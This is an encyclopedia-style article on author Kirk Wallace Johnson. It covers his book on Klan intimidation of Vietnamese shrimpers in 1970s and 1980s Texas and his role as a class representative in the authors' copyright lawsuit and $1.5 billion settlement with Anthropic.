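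Vietnamese refugees began arriving in Seadrift, a small harbour town on the Texas coast, in the mid-1970s. They learned to shrimp and became unwelcome competition, according to O'Donnell's (2022) review for The Economist, *Creatures of the Deep*. Kirkus Reviews' *The Fishermen and the Dragon* (2022) notes that white fishermen further up the coast in Galveston Bay had been happy to sell the newcomers junk boats at exorbitant prices. But catches were falling, and many white fishermen blamed the refugees.

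One of them, the Seadrift crabber Billy Joe Aplin, had first tried to rally the town against industrial plants that he believed were polluting the water, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Fishermen and the Dragon*. When that failed, he turned on the Vietnamese and started a series of confrontations. In August 1979 a young Vietnamese fisherman shot him dead. Prosecutors charged two brothers with murder, and a jury acquitted both on grounds of self-defence.

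The killing drew in the Ku Klux Klan. Seadrift's leaders eventually condemned the Klan's involvement, though the mayor had told a press conference that he would not try to bring the Vietnamese back. The campaign then moved about 150 miles up the coast to Galveston Bay. Louis Beam, a Vietnam veteran and the Klan's Texas leader, or Grand Dragon, was training a private army nearby.

At a rally in 1981, Beam gave the refugees 90 days to leave and set fire to an old boat with "U.S.S. Viet Cong" painted on it. Authors Unbound, Johnson's speaking agency, quotes him threatening that otherwise what followed would be "a helluva lot more violent than Vietnam". Johnson opens the book with a shrimp boat that cruised past the Kemah waterfront that year, carrying a cannon on its stern and armed men, some in Klan robes. An effigy of a Vietnamese fisherman hung from the rigging. Texas Observer's *‘The Fishermen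 and the Dragon’ Uncovers Racist Conflict in Galveston Bay History* (2022) also mentions firebombs, gunshots through windows and crosses burned in backyards. Beam called the campaign "guerilla theater" and thought others could copy it anywhere.

Many of the Vietnamese were ready to leave, but Nam Van Nguyen, a former colonel who had barely escaped the fall of Saigon, persuaded them to stay and go to court. He had bought a fish house on the bay without knowing anything about shrimping and become head of the local Vietnamese fishermen's association. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, represented the association. In May 1981, just before the shrimping season opened, federal judge Gabrielle McDonald issued an injunction ordering the Klan to stop intimidating the fishermen.

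The injunction protected the refugees' right to fish but could not improve the condition of the bays. Johnson argues that the white fishermen had blamed the wrong people, because petrochemical plants, oil spills and pesticides were poisoning the water. The later part of the book follows Diane Wilson, a white shrimper from Seadrift who spent decades fighting industrial polluters, often alongside Vietnamese fishermen. The polluters included a Taiwanese manufacturer that had been dumping toxic chemicals into the water. Wilson went on hunger strikes, filed lawsuits and was repeatedly arrested.

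Aplin's history fits the argument well, since he had targeted the plants before he targeted the refugees. But the fishermen also faced competition. The Texas Observer notes that white, Vietnamese and Hispanic fishermen all feared there were too many boats, and each new boat did take a share of a shrinking catch, whoever owned it. The competition was real and much easier to see than contamination, but the white fishermen were wrong to treat it as a Vietnamese problem. Determining how much each factor mattered would require measurements of the catch and the pollution over time, which interviews and case files can't supply.

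### Johnson's evidence and its critics

Penguin Random House, the publisher, lists the sources as unpublished records from the FBI and the federal firearms bureau (ATF), court files and scores of interviews. In KCRW's *Anti-Vietnamese racism and pollution spurred violence in Gulf Coast*, Johnson said he had sat across from Klansmen, law enforcement officers and ageing refugees who had "stared down the Klan". He also contacted Beam. He took some of the Vietnamese fishermen's accounts from interviews Tim Tsai recorded for the documentary *Seadrift* (2019), and retold stories from Wilson's memoir, *An Unreasonable Woman*.

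Penguin Random House also says that Johnson obtained confessions to crimes that had gone unsolved for more than 40 years. Getting them was an achievement, but confessions made that late need checking. People forget, and a former Klansman who no longer fears prosecution may exaggerate. Beam, for example, bragged about getting away with firebombing a Houston radio station. The federal records are especially useful because investigators compiled them much closer to the events.

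After years of resettling refugees, Johnson was hardly neutral when he wrote The Fishermen and the Dragon. He begins by calling the book an account of "a racist backlash against refugees fleeing a ruinous war". But he interviewed people on both sides, and reviewers generally trusted the result. Publishers Weekly found it "scrupulously reported", O'Donnell thought it thoroughly researched, and Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review.

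The Texas Observer's reviewer was more reserved, admiring how Johnson had woven the material together but pointing out that much of it was already available in documents, Wilson's memoir and Tsai's film. Some accounts had "as many holes as a fishing net" because people had died, forgotten or refused to talk. The criticism is fair, though the holes reflect the limits of the surviving evidence more than careless work. In 2023 the Texas Institute of Letters gave the book its Carr P. Collins Award for nonfiction.

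### Screen adaptations

Neither book has reached the screen. Shelf Awareness' *TV* (2022) reported that the television presenter Jenna Bush Hager and Universal International Studios had begun developing *The Feather Thief* as a series, with Johnson writing it. It was apparently still unmade in 2026, when TV Insider's *‘Today’s Jenna Bush Hager Teases ‘Twist’ in New Scripted TV Project* described a different show, *Protection*, as her first scripted television project. George Clooney's production company bought the rights to *The Fishermen and the Dragon* before publication, according to Fortune (2022), but there has been no sign of a production since. Authors Unbound and Nantucket Book Festival's *Kirk Wallace Johnson* both credit Johnson as the creator of *Drug Spies*, a scripted series about pharmaceutical espionage, but neither lists a broadcaster or release date, so it is probably still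 in development too.

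## Representing authors in the lawsuit against Anthropic

On 19 August 2024, Johnson, the novelist Andrea Bartz and the journalist Charles Graeber sued Anthropic, which makes the AI chatbot Claude, for copying their books without permission. As class representatives, they sought to represent everyone in the same legal position as well as themselves. The class eventually included the owners of 482,460 books. Most of these owners only had to fill in a claim form, but the representatives had to hand over records, answer questions under oath and help decide whether to accept a settlement.

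### The complaint and Johnson's three books

Bartz, Graeber and Johnson (2024), in *Class Action Complaint*, alleged that Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies of their books and "fed these pirated copies into its models". Their main evidence was Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books that a programmer had copied from a pirate site. Books3 was part of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and Anthropic had told reporters that it used the Pile to train Claude. According to press reports, Books3 included Johnson's memoir, *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*. For his other two books, the lawyers could say only that pirated copies were available online.

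Anthropic turned out to have downloaded far more than Books3. In June 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library, or website that distributes copyrighted books without permission. In July 2022, the company downloaded at least two million more from another, Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024, it began buying millions of print books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages.

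Anthropic had copied all three of Johnson's books. It had four pirated copies of *The Feather Thief*, from all three collections, and one of the memoir, from Books3. It had also bought and scanned both books. It had *The Fishermen and the Dragon* only as a scan, probably because the book came out a month after the PiLiMi download.

### The ruling on fair use

Anthropic argued that its copying was fair use, the US legal doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered each kind of copying separately in his *Order on Fair Use*, issued on 23 June 2025.

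Alsup ruled that training was fair use because the models used the books to learn how to produce new text, which he called "exceedingly transformative." He compared this to people who read widely, remember what they read and then write something of their own. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup said the case would have been different if they had. He also ruled that scanning was fair use, since each scan replaced a print copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed.

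But Anthropic had also used the pirated books to build a permanent library, and it kept them even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup ruled that fair use did not excuse this. The authors lost the argument about training, which was central to their complaint, but could go to trial over the piracy. Johnson's claim over *The Fishermen and the Dragon* was effectively finished, because Anthropic had not pirated that book, only bought and scanned it.

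### Whether Anthropic trained Claude on the pirated files

In the settlement it later signed, Anthropic stated that it had not used any part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets to train any model it had released commercially. This seems to contradict both the complaint and Alsup, who found that the company had trained various models on portions of Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. He added that at least one book by each of the three authors had gone through every stage of the process, including training.

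Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic's statement does not cover models it never released and does not mention Books3, the dataset the original complaint relied on. Anthropic therefore probably trained a model on at least one of Johnson's books, though not necessarily a model the public could use. No trial tested the company's statement. In June 2025, Alsup had complained that Anthropic resisted putting on record which copies it trained on and had taken back a spreadsheet showing the mix of data used to train various models.

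### Why Johnson's company held the role

Anthropic also argued that Johnson could not represent other copyright owners because he no longer owned any copyrights himself. They belonged to MJ + KJ, Inc., a company he owns with his wife. Authors use such "loan-out" companies to sign contracts and market their work. Johnson wrote *The Feather Thief* as a work for hire for MJ + KJ, so the company was its legal author from the start. He owned the rights to his memoir until 2025, when he transferred them to the company.

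In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), issued on 17 July, Alsup agreed that Johnson was no longer a suitable representative and appointed MJ + KJ instead. He also replaced Bartz with her company, while Graeber, who had kept his rights, served in his own name. The change made little practical difference. Alsup noted that an author who controls a loan-out company can sue in its name, and that Anthropic had little basis to object to how author and company divided the rights.

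Judge Alsup allowed a class action only for books from LibGen and PiLiMi, which had come with catalogues listing titles, authors and ISBNs. He excluded Books3 because its files had less information attached, and he thought it would be too difficult to work out whose books they were. This left out *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, the book that had brought Johnson into the case, because Anthropic's only pirated copy came from Books3. Johnson's company represented the class on the basis of *The Feather Thief* alone.

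### What the representatives did

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who later took over the case, listed the representatives' work in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Before the settlement, all three reviewed court filings, answered extensive requests for evidence, testified under oath in depositions and travelled to San Francisco for hearings. They then played a large part in negotiating the settlement, including the plan for dividing the money. They also edited the notices and claim form sent to class members and spoke to other authors about the settlement.

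The judge concluded that Johnson, Bartz and Graeber had "treated their responsibilities to the Class as their jobs". She relied on their own sworn statements, but no one who objected to the settlement questioned how they had done the work. She did not separate Johnson's contribution from the others'. Bartz wrote in her newsletter that she had spent "hundreds of hours" on the case. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, Graeber talked about the jobs he had turned down and the travel, and said, "I'm much poorer for this settlement, ironically."

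The authors' lawyers asked for a service award of $50,000 for each representative. Martínez-Olguín called that unreasonable and granted $15,000 each. She explained that higher awards can be right for people who risk retaliation, such as employees suing their employer, but that nobody had shown such a risk here.

### The settlement

Alsup had set the trial for December 2025. A jury could have awarded statutory damages of $200 to $150,000 per book without requiring owners to prove their losses. *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*, a Bloomberg report that the law firm Edelson reposted, reports that Anthropic said it was under "inordinate pressure" to settle because it might owe more than $1 trillion. At the maximum rate, damages would have been about that much for seven million copies and about $72 billion for the 482,460 books in the final class.

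The two sides announced their deal on 5 September 2025. *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms, reported that Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files. According to Lit Daily's *Litigator of the Week* (2025), Alsup was sceptical at first but gave preliminary approval on 25 September, after the lawyers answered his questions about how they would identify and notify the authors. Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

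In return, class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. They can still sue over anything Claude produces, or over anything the company has done since 25 August 2025. But the settlement ended the case, so Johnson and the others can't appeal the ruling that training was fair use. One trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, but Anthropic has relied on it. After the final approval, a company lawyer told NPR that "training AI on books is fair use under copyright law".

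### What each book earned

The lawyers had originally requested $300 million in fees and later reduced this to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded about $101.6 million, because she thought the larger sum would be a windfall for the hours they had worked. Her approved deductions leave the following, before interest:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
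| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for future costs | −$18,220,000 |
| Three service awards | −$45,000 |
| Left for copyright owners | $1,377,538,692 |

By 16 April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3%. Dividing the money equally among those books gives about $3,127 each. That is about $195 more than it would have been if the judge had not reduced the fees.

Authors usually have to share the payment with their publishers. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the default for books from traditional publishers is an equal split, although a publishing contract can set different shares. *The Feather Thief* is probably Johnson's only book on the Works List, the official list of books the settlement covers, since it is the only one Alsup traced to LibGen and PiLiMi. If so, an equal split would give MJ + KJ about $1,564, slightly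 more than a tenth of its service award.

According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, claimants could expect about 70% of their money in the week of 23 November 2026 and the rest after Anthropic's last payment into the fund. The first instalment was $2,203.56 a book, and Faisal reported on 28 November that it had begun to reach authors. Anthropic still owed $450 million, which its stock market flotation that month made due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

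### Objections from other authors

The court received 54 objections or comments, and the owners of 1,802 books opted out in time. Many objectors thought $3,000 was too little when the law allowed up to $150,000. Martínez-Olguín answered that $3,000 was four times the usual minimum of $750, and that the class could still have lost at trial or on appeal. This is a strong answer because Anthropic had already asked an appeals court to overturn the class certification. If Anthropic had won that appeal, the three plaintiffs could have carried on alone, but most other authors would probably never have sued.

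Other objectors wanted their own books added to the list. The class covered only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a copyright registered on time in the United States. The judge replied that anyone left out had lost nothing, since they could still sue. That is true, but without timely registration an author generally can't claim statutory damages, and proving the actual loss from one pirated copy would hardly be worth a lawyer's time.

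A third group asked for more than money. They wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources, license the books it used or stop training on scanned books. The judge said these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide. She also refused one objector's request to force a trial.

At least one owner who opted out of the settlement is suing for more money. Carlson LLC, which owns the *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* self-help books, sued Anthropic and Meta over 26 titles on 19 November 2026, according to Entangled Text's *Owner of 26 Don't Sweat the Small Stuff books sues Anthropic* (2026). At the maximum of $150,000 per title, Carlson would receive $3.9 million, compared with about $81,000 under the settlement if all 26 had qualified. But it has to pay for its own case and could receive nothing.

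### What Johnson has said about AI

Johnson called the settlement "the beginning of a fight on behalf of humans" who do not believe they have to "sacrifice everything on the altar of A.I." Bartz quoted this sentence, his clearest public comment, in *I Sued Anthropic, and the Unthinkable Happened*, which The New York Times published no later than 6 October 2025.

He also joined Bartz and Graeber in a statement when Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. It welcomed a step towards "real accountability for Anthropic" and warned other AI companies that they could not override creators' rights. Lawyers usually review press releases about a lawsuit, so the statement is weaker evidence of how Johnson himself would put it.

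The complaint was harsher, accusing Anthropic of having "cloaked itself in the rhetoric of 'AI safety'" while building its business on stolen books. Johnson, as a plaintiff, presumably approved the document, but his lawyers wrote it. They were also accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy, and took no position on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

Bartz told NPR that she would like an international treaty on AI, similar to a non-proliferation agreement. Johnson does not appear to have said anything in public about the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it.
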